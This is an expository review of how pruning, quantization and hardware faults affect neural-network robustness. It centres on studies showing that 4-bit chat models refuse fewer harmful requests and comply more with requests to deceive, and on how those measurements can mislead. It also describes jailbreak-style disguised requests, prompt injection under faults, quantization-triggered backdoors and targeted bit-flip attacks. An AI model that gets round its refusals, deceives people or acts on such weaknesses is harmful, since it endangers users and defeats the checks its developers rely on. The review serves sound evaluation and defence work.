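Pruned networks have usable gradients, so attacks on them are easier to interpret. In Shen and colleagues' tests, light pruning often raised accuracy under attack and heavy pruning usually lowered it. ResNet-101's average accuracy across seven attacks was 30.3% at full size, 53.9% with 45% of its parameters removed and 9.4% with 89% removed. Distilled networks scored about 70%. But the stronger PGD setting changed each pixel by only about one brightness level, an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget, so all these networks might fail a standard test. The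 mixed results don't contradict Barsbey and colleagues' bound, which doesn't cover pruning itself.

### Attacks that carry over from one build to another

*AERIAL* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026), the most careful comparison of attacks on compressed networks, tests networks that use brain signals from scalp electrodes (EEG) to identify which of four movements a person is imagining. Its percentages don't apply to photographs, but the study is still informative about image classifiers because it uses small convolutional networks and the same pruning, quantization and PGD attack, and because it includes the checks for masking that many image studies leave out.

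| EEGNet build | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 57.4% | 22.8% |
| 50% pruned | 58.4% | 23.6% |
| 70% pruned | 26.0% | 24.0% |
| 8-bit | 57.4% | 22.6% |

Neither 50% pruning nor 8-bit quantization made the network noticeably more robust to attack. The 70% pruned network has the highest accuracy under attack, but only because it is close to guessing among four classes even without an attack, so an attack can't lower its accuracy much.

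Rehman and Shafique then attacked one build with inputs designed to fool another. An attacker may have a published full-precision network but not the compressed version in a product. They measured transfer efficiency, the accuracy drop from these borrowed inputs divided by the drop from inputs made for the attacked build. A value of 1 means the borrowed attack works as well as a direct one. Inputs made for the full-precision network had a transfer efficiency of 0.994 on the 8-bit build and 0.963 on the 50% pruned build. The gap was larger for a second network, with values of 0.979 and 0.897.

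The slopes of the networks differ in a similar way. On a scale where 1 means two builds' slopes point in exactly the same direction, the 8-bit EEGNet scored 0.998 against the original and the 50% pruned one scored 0.921. Pruning changes which alterations do the most damage, while 8-bit rounding hardly does. The protection is small, though, because at an efficiency of 0.963 the borrowed attack still lowers the pruned EEGNet's accuracy by about 33.5 points instead of 34.8.

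The borrowed attacks also checked for masking, which would have made them more effective than direct attacks. They left the 8-bit build with 22.8% accuracy, compared with 22.6% under direct attacks. These 8-bit networks were simulated, which allowed the attacks to treat rounding as smooth, so Rehman and Shafique also ran real ones on a small Nvidia computer. The two versions gave the same answer for 95% to 98% of inputs, attacked or not. The 8-bit EEGNet took twice as long as the original on that computer because some of its layers still ran at full precision and the data had to be converted back and forth.

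### Adversarial fine-tuning after compression

Compression doesn't protect a network against attack, so developers have to add protection. Full adversarial training takes a lot of computation. In *Adversarial Fine-tuning of Compressed Neural Networks*, Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues (2024) instead compressed an ordinary network and then trained it on attacked images for only three passes through the data. The table shows their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with attacks limited to the usual 8 brightness levels. The pruned networks had half their weights removed.

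| Network | Training after compression | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, uncompressed | | 88.7% | 0.1% |
| Adversarially trained, uncompressed | | 85.7% | 57.2% |
| Ordinary, pruned | Adversarial | 82.0% | 57.0% |
| Ordinary, 8-bit | Adversarial | 84.2% | 60.0% |
| Adversarially trained, pruned | None | 75.0% | 35.3% |
| Adversarially trained, pruned | Ordinary | 89.3% | 3.3% |
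| Adversarially trained, 8-bit | None | 85.6% | 58.1% |
| Adversarially trained, 8-bit | Ordinary | 90.8% | 4.0% |

The brief adversarial training took about 10 minutes, compared with 118 for full adversarial training, and gave similar accuracy under attack. It lowered clean accuracy by 6.8 points for the pruned network and 4.5 for the 8-bit one.

Ordinary fine-tuning almost eliminated the robustness of previously robust networks. Engineers routinely fine-tune after pruning to recover lost accuracy, and they might not notice the drop in robustness here because clean accuracy rose from 75.0% to 89.3%. Quantizing the adversarially trained network to 8 bits without further training preserved both its clean accuracy and its robustness.

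The robust accuracies are probably too high. Thorsteinsson and colleagues tested only with PGD, the same attack they had used in training, which they acknowledge as a limitation. In the tests of shifted and attacked images, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 49.4% robust accuracy under a stronger attack. The briefly trained 8-bit network also did better than the fully trained original, which is odd. Masked gradients could have caused this, and testing with a stronger attack or one that doesn't use gradients would help show whether they did.

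### Testing the compressed build

Anyone who compresses a network should therefore repeat both the natural-shift and adversarial tests on the compressed version. The natural-shift test should run the original and compressed networks on the same shifted images and compare the results separately for each corruption and class. It should also include an ordinary network of the same size as the compressed one, because it may do better than a pruned network.

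To attack a quantized network, the tester needs gradients that rounding hasn't flattened. The tester can compute them on a simulated version of the network, as Rehman and Shafique did, and then run the altered inputs on the actual quantized network. Gradient masking is easier to spot if the tester also tries inputs that fool the full-precision network and an attack that uses no gradients.

The software that runs the network has to stay the same before and after compression. *LoopQ* (2026) tested quantized models that control robots from camera images and written instructions, and found that changing this software alone changed their robustness. Every model also succeeded less often on altered tasks than on the standard ones. Most of that drop was already present in the original models, but quantization caused some additional failures that did not appear on the standard tasks.

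## Language models before and after quantization

Many people who run a chat model on a phone or laptop use a 4-bit copy, which is about a quarter of the original's size and often comes from a third party. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests and usually test the refusals on the original. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, points out that people check whether the copy is still capable but assume its refusals are unchanged. A copy that refuses fewer harmful requests than the original lacks resource-constrained robustness. It may also lack adversarial robustness, because some users word their requests to get around the refusals.

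### How rounding to 4 bits works

A 4-bit number can take 16 values. A simple method divides the weights into groups of 64 and places 16 evenly spaced levels from the smallest weight in each group to the largest. If a group runs from −0.30 to 0.45, the levels are 0.05 apart. A weight of 0.12 rounds to the nearest level, 0.10. For this weight, the file stores only the level's number, 8 (counting from zero), and the computer recovers the rounded weight as $-0.30+8\times0.05$.

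Each group's starting point and spacing also take 16 bits each, so with groups of 64, storage takes $4+32/64=4.5$ bits per weight. Groups of 32 usually have a narrower range and so smaller errors, but they require 5 bits per weight. In two models that Kaya measured, the rounding error in a typical weight matrix was about 9% of the matrix's magnitude.

Three formats come up repeatedly in the research:

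- GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, and comes in sizes from Q8_0 (about 8.5 bits per weight) through Q4_K_M (about 5) down to Q2_K.
- AWQ runs sample text through the model and rescales the weights so that the most influential ones lose less in rounding.
- GPTQ also uses sample text, but it rounds the weights step by step and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the error.

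### Fewer refusals at the same text quality

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether compressed models that still write well also refuse harmful requests as often as before. The study covers 51 combinations of model and format, made up of 45 compressed builds and one baseline for each of six models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. A build counts as a hidden danger if its text quality falls by no more than 2 percentage points while its refusals of harmful requests fall by at least 10. For a near-hidden danger, the limit on quality loss is 5 points. Nine builds were hidden dangers and one was a near-hidden danger. BERTScore, the quality measure in the table, compares the meaning of an answer with that of a reference answer.

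| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
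| Mistral 7B (near-hidden) | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds are in the table. Both builds of Qwen2.5 1.5B in these formats lost both quality and refusals, so a quality check would have caught the problem. None of the 22 GGUF builds from Q8_0 down to Q4_K_M was a hidden danger, and their refusal rates changed by at most 2.7 points according to an automatic judge, a language model that reads and labels each reply. AWQ and GPTQ builds use about as many bits as Q4_K_M, so the number of bits can't explain the difference.

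Other differences between the runs might explain part of it. The GGUF builds ran in different software from the AWQ and GPTQ builds, and different software can add different text around a user's request. Llama 3.2 1B's text quality also improved by 8 points, which would be an odd result of rounding alone, so something besides the weights may have changed for that model.

Kadadekar also reports that all 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure had a positive correlation in some models and a negative one in others. The builds in the table are better evidence that a quality check isn't enough. Each correlation uses only a handful of builds, and if the signs for six models were decided by coin tosses, about 97% of pairings would still be mixed.

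The size of the losses depends on the scoring method. The judge's largest change for any GPTQ build was 51.4 points, versus 68.2 in the table. Its largest change for Q3_K_S was 8.2 points, which would leave the Llama build below the 10-point threshold. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the first on 89.9% of 11,470 labels, and its labels did not change the category of any of the ten builds, but no human checked the labels. Builds that refused less began their remaining refusals in more varied ways, so a detector that looks for stock phrases could miss some of them.

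### Scoring errors that look like effects of quantization

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, write the measured change in a score as

$$\Delta_{\text{measured}}=\Delta_{\text{true}}+\Delta_{\text{instrument}},$$

where the last term is the change in the scoring method's own error. Suppose a model refuses 60% of harmful requests both before and after quantization. A keyword detector recognizes 90% of the original's refusals but only 80% of the 4-bit build's, because their wording has changed. If it makes no other errors, the measured refusal rate falls from 54% to 48%, although the true rate is the same. A detector that missed the same share in both builds could make a real change look smaller, but couldn't create one.

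The researchers examined eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Their first keyword detector missed refusals typed with a curly apostrophe and refusals that began after the first 200 characters. After fixing both problems, they measured a 4.7-point drop in refusals after quantization to 4 bits. Two people then labelled 100 replies, and the researchers used most of these labels to correct the automatic counts. The corrected drop was 3.6 points. The rate of harmful answers rose by only 2.6 points, because some of the replies that were no longer refusals were harmless.

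The correction assumes that replies with the same automatic labels are equally likely to be harmful in both builds. If the 4-bit replies were 2.6 points less likely to be harmful than the automatic labels indicate, the rise would disappear. The range for this difference estimated from the human labels, −23 to +31 points, is too wide to rule that out. The direction of the change in refusals is more certain, since a separate classifier and the keyword detector both showed the same direction in all eight models.

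Multiple-choice tests were even more sensitive to the scoring method. A tester can calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer's text, or label the answers with letters and see which letter the model picks. On a test that requires distinguishing correct answers from made-up ones, 4-bit quantization raised SmolLM2-1.7B's accuracy by 9.8 points when the tester averaged the log-probabilities of the words in each answer, but by only 0.8 points when the tester added them up. With lettered answers, quantization lowered accuracy by 13.6 points.

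Some of these models' answers depended little on what the lettered options said. SmolLM2-135M scored 97.5% when the right answer came first and 0.5% when it came last. After quantization, five of the eight models picked the first option more often and three picked it less often. Across all models and tests, the changes measured with the two methods had a correlation of only 0.10, whereas random noise alone would have limited it to about 0.77.

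Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, found that quantization affected some of a model's behaviours much more than others. At 4 bits, Qwen3-4B followed clear instructions almost as often as before (82% against 83%), but it complied with 53.7% of requests to deceive, up from 42.7%. On SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that a model should refuse, compliance rose from 14.7% to 19.0%, while an AWQ build complied with 11.0%. Each figure comes from one run on 300 prompts, without confidence intervals. Treating the two sets of replies as independent gives a margin of error of about 8 points for deception and 6 for SORRY-Bench. Only the rise in deception is clearly larger than its margin, and it is the largest of 12 comparisons.

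The smaller Qwen3-1.7B seemed to lose much more of its refusals at 4 bits, where its compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 56.7% to 77.6%. But 42% of the 4-bit replies were highly repetitive, compared with 3% of the original's. At least 19.6% of the 4-bit replies must therefore have been both repetitive and labelled as compliant, which is nearly as large as the 20.9-point rise in compliance. The 4-bit build had mostly lost the ability to write, and its score on a programming test fell from 41% to 9%.

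Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) report a clearer case of the same problem in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*. One 8-bit method left Gemma 7B producing only irrelevant or meaningless text, but two automatic classifiers scored every harmful request as a successful attack. Anyone who reads only the refusal rate could therefore mistake a broken model for a dangerous one. They excluded this quantized model from their later analysis.

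### Churn without a change in the rate

Kaya fixed the main tests in advance and tested three chat models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, in two settings. In the first, the model receives a harmful request and the start of a compliant reply, and the tester records whether the model continues to comply. In the second, the model receives a request worded to get past its refusals and writes the whole reply itself. Every build receives the same prompts, so the tester can compare replies one by one.

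Before testing 4-bit builds, Kaya measured how much replies change when they shouldn't. Running the original twice gave identical text. The null build, a comparison that should show no effect, was an 8-bit build that assigns nearly the same probabilities to ordinary text as the original. In the first setting, only 7% to 35% of its replies matched the original's word for word, and the judge's label changed on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts for the three models. The overall rate of harmful replies changed by only +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 percentage points, which chance could explain.

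On many prompts, a model is probably about as likely to refuse as to comply, and a tiny difference in one probability can change an early word and then everything after it. At 4 bits, Llama's label changed on 104 of 562 prompts (a churn of 18.5%), but the rate stayed the same because 52 changed in each direction. Chat programs usually pick words partly at random, and with such sampling, two runs of the original Llama disagreed on 18.9% of prompts.

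A paired test therefore uses only the prompts on which the label changed. If quantization has no overall effect, those changes should split about evenly between the two directions. But for Qwen2.5-3B in the first setting, only the 4-bit build gave a harmful reply on 68 prompts, and only the original did on 33. The net increase of 35 harmful replies across 562 prompts raised the rate from 18.0% to 24.2%, a rise of 6.2 percentage points (95% interval 2.8 to 9.8).

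### Two shifts in opposite directions

Llama-3.2-3B changed in the second setting and in the opposite direction. It complied with 45.0% of the disguised requests before quantization and 34.8% after, a drop of 10.3 points. Its 8-bit build dropped by 1.3 points. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either setting. Its 4-bit build complied 10 points more often on a first set of 200 disguised requests, but on 400 new ones the increase was 3.8 points and didn't pass the corrected significance test. Llama's drop was 14.5 points on the first set and persisted on the new one.

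The 4-bit Llama refused more disguised harmful requests, but it also refused more harmless requests written in a similar style (15.2%, up from 9.5%), so it had not become better at recognizing harm. Kaya had not specified the comparison on harmless requests in advance.

Human labels confirmed the direction of Qwen2.5-3B's shift but not its size. Kaya labelled 800 replies without seeing which build had written them and estimated a rise of 19.4 points, with a wide interval from 6.0 to 33.4. The judge marked 21% of this model's replies as harmful, compared with 38% under the human labels. Much of the gap came from replies that the test cut off after 128 tokens (words or parts of words), often just as the model began to comply.

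A general loss of ability doesn't explain the shifts. Judged by the probability each quantized model gave to the original model's harmless replies, Llama lost the least of the three models at 4 bits, but it had the largest shift. A different 4-bit format, MXFP4, caused the largest loss on this measure in every model but barely changed Qwen2.5-3B's rate in the first setting.

### Matched perturbations

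A 4-bit build differs from the original by a particular pattern of small errors in its weights. Any change of that size might push a given model in the same direction, or the direction might depend on the pattern. To tell which, Kaya built models with equally large errors in other patterns. If $W$ is a matrix of original weights and $E$ is its rounding error, the 4-bit build uses $W+E$, and the mirror build uses $W-E$, which moves every weight equally far in the opposite direction. Other controls shuffle the errors within each group or replace them with random noise of the same overall size. The table applies some of these to five invented weights from the group in the earlier example.

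| Original | −0.30 | −0.04 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded to 4 bits | −0.30 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Mirror | −0.30 | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| Shuffled errors | −0.28 | −0.04 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Half the error | −0.30 | −0.045 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

The next table gives the measured change in compliance, in percentage points, for the two models that had shifted.

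| Build | Qwen2.5-3B, reply already begun | Llama-3.2-3B, disguised requests |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirror | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Average of six shuffled or random builds | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |

Reversing the errors reversed the sign of the change, and larger errors in the same pattern produced larger changes. Neither mirror build differed significantly from its original, but each differed clearly from the 4-bit build. The changes in the shuffled and random builds averaged close to zero. Kaya concludes that both shifts come from the specific rounding error, not its size.

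The evidence is clearer for Qwen2.5-3B than for Llama. Llama's six shuffled and random builds shifted refusals by −7.3 to +6.5 points, so an arbitrary disturbance of this size can also change refusals considerably in either direction. The three shuffled builds all shifted refusals in the same direction as the real build, by 4.8 points on average, and up to a third of Llama's shift might not depend on the sign of the errors. Six builds are also too few to tell how unusual the real error's effect is.

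A general quality check can miss a drop in compliance. The likelihood score of Llama's half-error build differed from the original's by only 0.005, compared with 0.038 for the ordinary 4-bit build, but the half-error build was already 5.8 points less compliant.

Examining the models' internal activity didn't help much either. Earlier research had found a direction in a model's internal activity that is associated with refusing. Rounding errors moved both models along this direction as predicted, but also in builds and settings where behaviour hadn't changed. Kadadekar found that the direction stayed almost the same in every AWQ and GPTQ build, including those that had lost most of their refusals.

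### Why audits disagree

If each build has its own rounding error, two audits of the same model can give opposite results even if both are done correctly. Kadadekar's GPTQ build of Llama 3.2 3B refused 20.9 points less often than the original, whereas Kaya's complied 5.2 points less often. The two builds came from different conversion software, but the tests also used different prompts, mostly undisguised requests in one and disguised ones in the other, so rounding error may not be the only cause of the disagreement.

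The two audits agree on some results. In both, Q4_K_M changed refusals little, despite using only about 5 bits per weight. On SORRY-Bench, 4-bit quantization raised compliance by 4.3 points for the Qwen3-4B that Agnihotri and colleagues tested and by 3.8 points for the later version that Kaya tested. Results at 8 bits were mostly close to those at full precision.

Al Hakim and colleagues compared five quantization methods on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Apart from the broken Gemma build, the 8-bit methods changed the models less than AWQ and GPTQ did. GPTQ lowered Qwen2.5 7B's share of safe replies by 0.1 percentage points for requests in English, 6.8 in Korean and 9.1 in Arabic, so an audit in English would have missed most of the decline. Part of the decline may come from meaningless replies, which the researchers counted separately from safe ones.

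The results for Llama 3.1 8B look like another effect of the scoring. GPTQ quantization lowered the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice safety test from 76.5% to 34.7%, but raised its rate of harmful replies on one set of dangerous requests only from 6.1% to 6.7%. Quantization may have reduced the model's ability to handle the answer format more than its tendency to refuse.

The same researchers tried to preserve refusals of harmful requests by keeping the weights that matter most for safety and fairness at 16 bits and rounding the rest to 4. This worked in most of their tests, and the protected models often refused more of these requests than the originals did. But their main version keeps 60% of the weights at 16 bits, for an average of about 11 bits per weight. An ordinary 8-bit model is smaller and seldom needs the protection. A version that kept 20% of the weights at 16 bits, averaging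 about 6.4 bits, also reduced harmful replies in Llama.

### Quantized models that write code

Code is easier to score than refusals, because a program either passes its tests or doesn't. In *Smaller = Weaker?*, Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared 12 code-writing models, ranging from 350 million to 33 billion parameters, with their quantized versions. They altered the description of each programming task by capitalizing random letters, substituting synonyms, or translating it into German and back. They call these changes adversarial attacks, but they didn't search for the most damaging wording, so the test is closer to one of natural robustness.

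The quantized model was more robust than the original in 65 of 126 comparisons (51.6%) and less robust in 54 (42.9%), with 7 ties. Chance alone could easily produce this difference, so the result gives little reason to think that quantization makes code models more robust. It is still useful evidence that quantization doesn't consistently make them less robust. Models with 1 to 3 billion parameters more often became more robust after quantization, and those above 7 billion more often became less robust, but there were many exceptions.

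The measure also doesn't account for each model's initial accuracy. It divides the percentage points the original model loses on altered descriptions by the points the quantized model loses, and a ratio above 1 is taken as favouring the quantized model. If the original falls from 60% to 50% and the quantized model from 40% to 32%, the ratio is $10/8=1.25$, although the quantized model lost a fifth of its correct answers and the original only a sixth. The ratio can also be large by chance when the losses amount to only a few problems.

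Fang and colleagues also added random noise to the weights, and the quantized models usually withstood more of it than the originals. But their program added noise only to "gradient-related parameters", the numbers that training would adjust. Weights stored as 4-bit or 8-bit integers normally aren't among these, so the noise may have missed most of the quantized model. If so, the experiment disturbed the original models much more than the quantized ones.

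### Comparing a build with its original

A tester should run the compressed build and its original on the same inputs, as with image classifiers. For chat models, the test should also include a null build and some harmless prompts. Abbas and colleagues found that 4-bit quantization raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts by 22.4 percentage points in one small model and lowered it by 15.2 in another.

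The number of prompts determines how small a change the test can detect. If the churn is $c$ and there are $n$ prompts, the 95% margin of error for the change in the rate is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{c/n}.$$

With a churn of 18% and 562 prompts, the margin is 3.5 points, which matches the interval for Qwen2.5-3B. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 7,000 prompts. People should also label some of the replies, especially those on which the builds or automatic judges disagree, and check whether the quantized build still writes coherent text.

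An 8-bit build doesn't always behave enough like the full-precision model to serve as a control. In Abbas and colleagues' tests, 8-bit quantization raised SmolLM2-1.7B's refusal rate by about 10 percentage points. Their 8-bit method rounds the values passing through the network as well as the weights, and it made answers depend on which other prompts were in the same batch. Rearranging the batches changed up to 6.4% of answers, compared with at most 0.6% at full precision. Their 4-bit method rounds only the weights and was about as stable as full precision. A careful tester would use the same batches and hardware for every build, since machines also differ in their arithmetic.

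Attackers can also exploit quantization deliberately, by preparing a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once someone quantizes it.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small open models. The chat models in these studies have at most 8 billion parameters, and the largest code model has 33 billion. Al Hakim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which larger models behaved more consistently across quantization methods, but none of these experiments tested a current frontier model. Outsiders can't run the comparison on a closed model without the original weights. A company that hosts an open model may not disclose which build it runs.

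## Hardware faults and differences in arithmetic

Hardware can change a model's answers even when nobody has changed the weights or the input. Chips occasionally make errors, which can be enormous. Even chips that work correctly can add the same numbers in different orders, which very often causes tiny rounding differences.

### Kinds of fault

A transient fault happens once, for instance when radiation flips a bit in memory or a signal inside a chip arrives too late. An intermittent fault returns under certain conditions, such as high temperature or heavy load. A permanent fault comes from a manufacturing defect or from wear and doesn't go away, although *LLM-PRISM* (2026) points out that it may cause errors only some of the time.

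Hardware often fails visibly, and the job stops. Meta reported a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours during one large training run, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). Silent data corruption is harder to handle because it produces wrong results without warning. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) attributes 1.4% of the unexpected GPU interruptions during Meta's Llama 3 training to silent corruption, but that figure includes only detected cases.

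Attackers can also cause faults. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program repeatedly accesses the same rows of memory until bits flip in neighbouring rows. These are ordinary bit flips, but the attacker has some control over where they happen.

### What one flipped bit does

Large models usually run in bf16, a 16-bit format with 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 7 for the fraction. The exponent sets the number's size as a power of two, and the computer stores it with 127 added. The number 0.5 is $2^{-1}$, so its stored exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary. If the first of these bits flips to 1, the stored exponent becomes 254 and the number becomes $2^{127}$, or about $1.7\times10^{38}$. The exponent bits are numbered from 0 (lowest) to 7 (highest). According to *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026), flipping exponent bit $j$ from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by $2^{2^j}$,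 and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides by the same amount. A flip in the fraction does much less, changing 0.5 to 0.75 at most.

An 8-bit integer stores a level between −128 and 127, which the computer multiplies by a step size to get the weight. Flipping one bit changes the level by a power of two, from 1 up to 128. If the step size is 0.01, a weight of 0.5 is stored as level 50, and the worst flip changes it to level −78, which is a weight of −0.78.

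| Format | Before | After the worst single flip |
|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 0.5 | $1.7\times10^{38}$ |
| float16 (5 exponent bits) | 0.5 | 32,768 |
| 8-bit integer, step 0.01 | 0.5 | −0.78 |

A format with a smaller range therefore limits the damage from a bit flip. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) found that models recovered best from flips in integers, followed by float16, float32 and bf16. Float32 has as many exponent bits as bf16 but twice as many bits in total, so a random flip is half as likely to hit the top exponent bit. Integer formats are still vulnerable because their step size is usually a floating-point number, and a flip in that number changes every weight that shares it.

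### Fault injection in language models

Real faults are too rare and unpredictable for most experiments, so researchers create them. In fault injection, a tester runs a model normally, runs it again with some bits flipped, and compares the results. Huang and colleagues' software can imitate a calculation error by altering an intermediate result, or a memory error by altering a stored weight, which then stays wrong for the rest of the answer.

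Researchers tested three models with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters on 13 benchmarks, flipping one bit per run and running every question ten times. Averaged over the models, the largest losses were 4.2 percentage points on BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions, and 5.0 on HumanEval, which consists of programming tasks.

When bit flips caused calculation errors while Microsoft's Phi model was processing BoolQ prompts in float16, most of the accuracy loss came from the top exponent bit. Flipping that bit reduced accuracy from 84.0% to 62.8%, while flips in any other position left it above 80%. A random flip hits the top exponent bit one time in 16, which would lower average accuracy by about 1.3 points, the same as the measured drop for random bits.

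On multiple-choice questions, calculation errors also did the most harm when they occurred at the first token the model wrote, because that token is usually the answer. Average accuracy on BoolQ was 83.7% both without faults and with errors after the first token, 82.8% with errors while the model read the prompt, and 79.5% with errors at the first token. For long answers, memory errors tended to do more harm than calculation errors because a wrong weight affects every token that follows. On HumanEval, accuracy was 38.2% with memory errors that began while the model read the prompt, compared with 40.2% with calculation errors.

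All these runs contained a fault, so the losses show how much harm a fault does when it happens but not how often faults happen.

### Faults in agents

An agent, a model that acts through software tools over many steps, can sometimes detect a mistake and retry. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) ran agents 6,814 times on 218 tasks. In over 4,300 of those runs, they flipped two bits in one random weight. On HomeBench, which tests smart-home commands, the faults lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy from 75.6% to 71.4% and increased its average output length by 51%.

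Output grew by 38% across all three benchmarks. Nearly all of the increase came from runs in which the model repeated a single token until it reached the length limit. Agents never recovered from this, partly because the test software ended the run when a turn contained no valid action. They sometimes recovered after sending a tool a malformed command. Qwen3.6-27B still completed the task in 24% of these cases, by checking that nothing had happened or by comparing the command with the tool's instructions. IBM's Granite4.1-30B did so in only 3%.

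Some faults caused the agent to make mistakes while still writing fluently. For example, it might misread a number or report a problem to the wrong person. A check for valid commands would miss these errors.

On average, the faults had little effect on security. The success rate of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, changed by at most 1.6 percentage points in any of the three models. But one fault, which the researchers picked because it had already caused a security failure, raised the rate from 31% to 43% without lowering performance on the ordinary tasks. In a separate test, faults raised Qwen3.6-27B's rate of harmful decisions from 33% to 42% and slightly lowered the other two models' rates. Rubey and colleagues call for more rigorous statistics to separate such changes from ordinary variation between runs.

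They flipped two bits because the error-correcting memory in modern GPUs repairs single flips. However, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) note in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that the usual codes detect two-bit errors but can't repair them. On protected memory, many of these faults would therefore trigger an alarm instead of corrupting an agent's work unnoticed.

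### Random flips and targeted flips

Random and targeted flips are the average case and the worst case of the same fault. Write $f_b$ for the model after the set of bits $b$ has flipped. The expected loss under random faults is $\mathbb{E}_b[L(f_b(x),y)]$, while an attacker who can flip up to $k$ bits aims for

$$\max_{|b|\le k} L(f_b(x),y).$$

The number $k$ plays the same role as the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ in an attack on the input.

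An attacker can need far fewer bit flips to ruin a model than random faults would. *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) flipped each weight bit of a small 8-bit language model, OPT-125M, with a probability of 3 in 10,000, or about 200,000 bits per trial. Most of the 500 trials left the model close to normal, but in 26 of them (5.2%) it could no longer predict ordinary text. When Liu and Chen traced some of these collapses, they found single bits that could each ruin the model on their own. If such bits caused all 26 collapses, the model would have about 180 of them among its roughly 680 million weight bits. A single random flip would then have about a 1 in 4 million chance of hitting one, whereas an attacker who knew where they were would need only one flip.

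These bits are so damaging because their weights are multiplied by unusually large incoming values. An error of $\Delta W$ in a weight changes the layer's output by $x\,\Delta W$, where $x$ is the incoming value. In the layer that Liu and Chen examined, most incoming values were between −0.2 and 0.2, but one channel reached about 6, which made the effect of the same weight error on the output about 30 times as large. The fatal bits they traced all belonged to weights on that channel. An integer format limits the error in a weight but not this magnification. Liu and Chen also cite an attack that severely degraded an 8-bit Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters by flipping three bits.

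The defence mixes the channels so that no single one is as large, and adjusts the weights to compensate. An attacker then has to change thousands of bits to reproduce a given failure that previously took one. The defence made reading a prompt 5% to 14% slower and writing each token up to 10% slower. It protects only the main weight matrices, so an attacker could still target the step sizes.

### Silent corruption during training

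A hardware fault during training can permanently affect the finished model, even if the faulty chip is no longer in use. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied this on 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service because of silent corruption. They trained the same model on each faulty machine and on a healthy one, using software that makes healthy machines produce bit-identical results, so any difference between the two came from the fault.

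On the worst machine, 2.9% of the values from the attention layers' forward computation were wrong, but on most machines fewer than 1 in 50,000 were. Individual values could be wrong by a factor of more than 100. The effect on each training step was still small. The error in the gradient, which determines how training adjusts the weights, was never more than 5.1% of the gradient's size.

In training from scratch, the loss on the faulty machines was nearly identical to the loss on the healthy one, but the weights drifted steadily apart. This drift may not matter much. When the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions, most faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's, and their answers differed no more than if the training examples had come in a different order. But on a reading comprehension task, one machine's loss jumped near the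 end of training, and the resulting model had 0% accuracy, compared with 90.8% for the healthy machine's. Other machines had similar jumps earlier in training and recovered.

All 15 machines had failed the provider's tests, so the sample leaves out defects that such tests miss. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) found that some faulty GPUs at ByteDance pass general stress tests but fail on particular training data. The paper's diagnosis system reruns the exact workload that went wrong, and ByteDance has used it to deal with 40 incidents.

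In fault-injection studies, researchers choose which bit to corrupt and when. Altenbernd and colleagues altered the inputs to matrix multiplications while training models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Only flips in exponent bits had a measurable effect on the final loss. Faults in the backward pass, which computes the gradient, often did lasting harm, while faults in the forward pass, which computes the predictions, did little. Training software normally scales down any gradient above a set size, and this prevented most of the worst damage. But if the gradient's size became infinite, the scaling set every value to zero, which discarded the whole step. One faulty chip could therefore waste a step for every GPU in a run that uses thousands.

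Their remedy is to watch for sudden jumps in the size of weight updates and repeat any suspicious step. This restored the loss to its fault-free level in all three models and slowed training by about 1%. But they switched the fault off for the repeated step, and a real intermittent fault may well still be present when the step is repeated.

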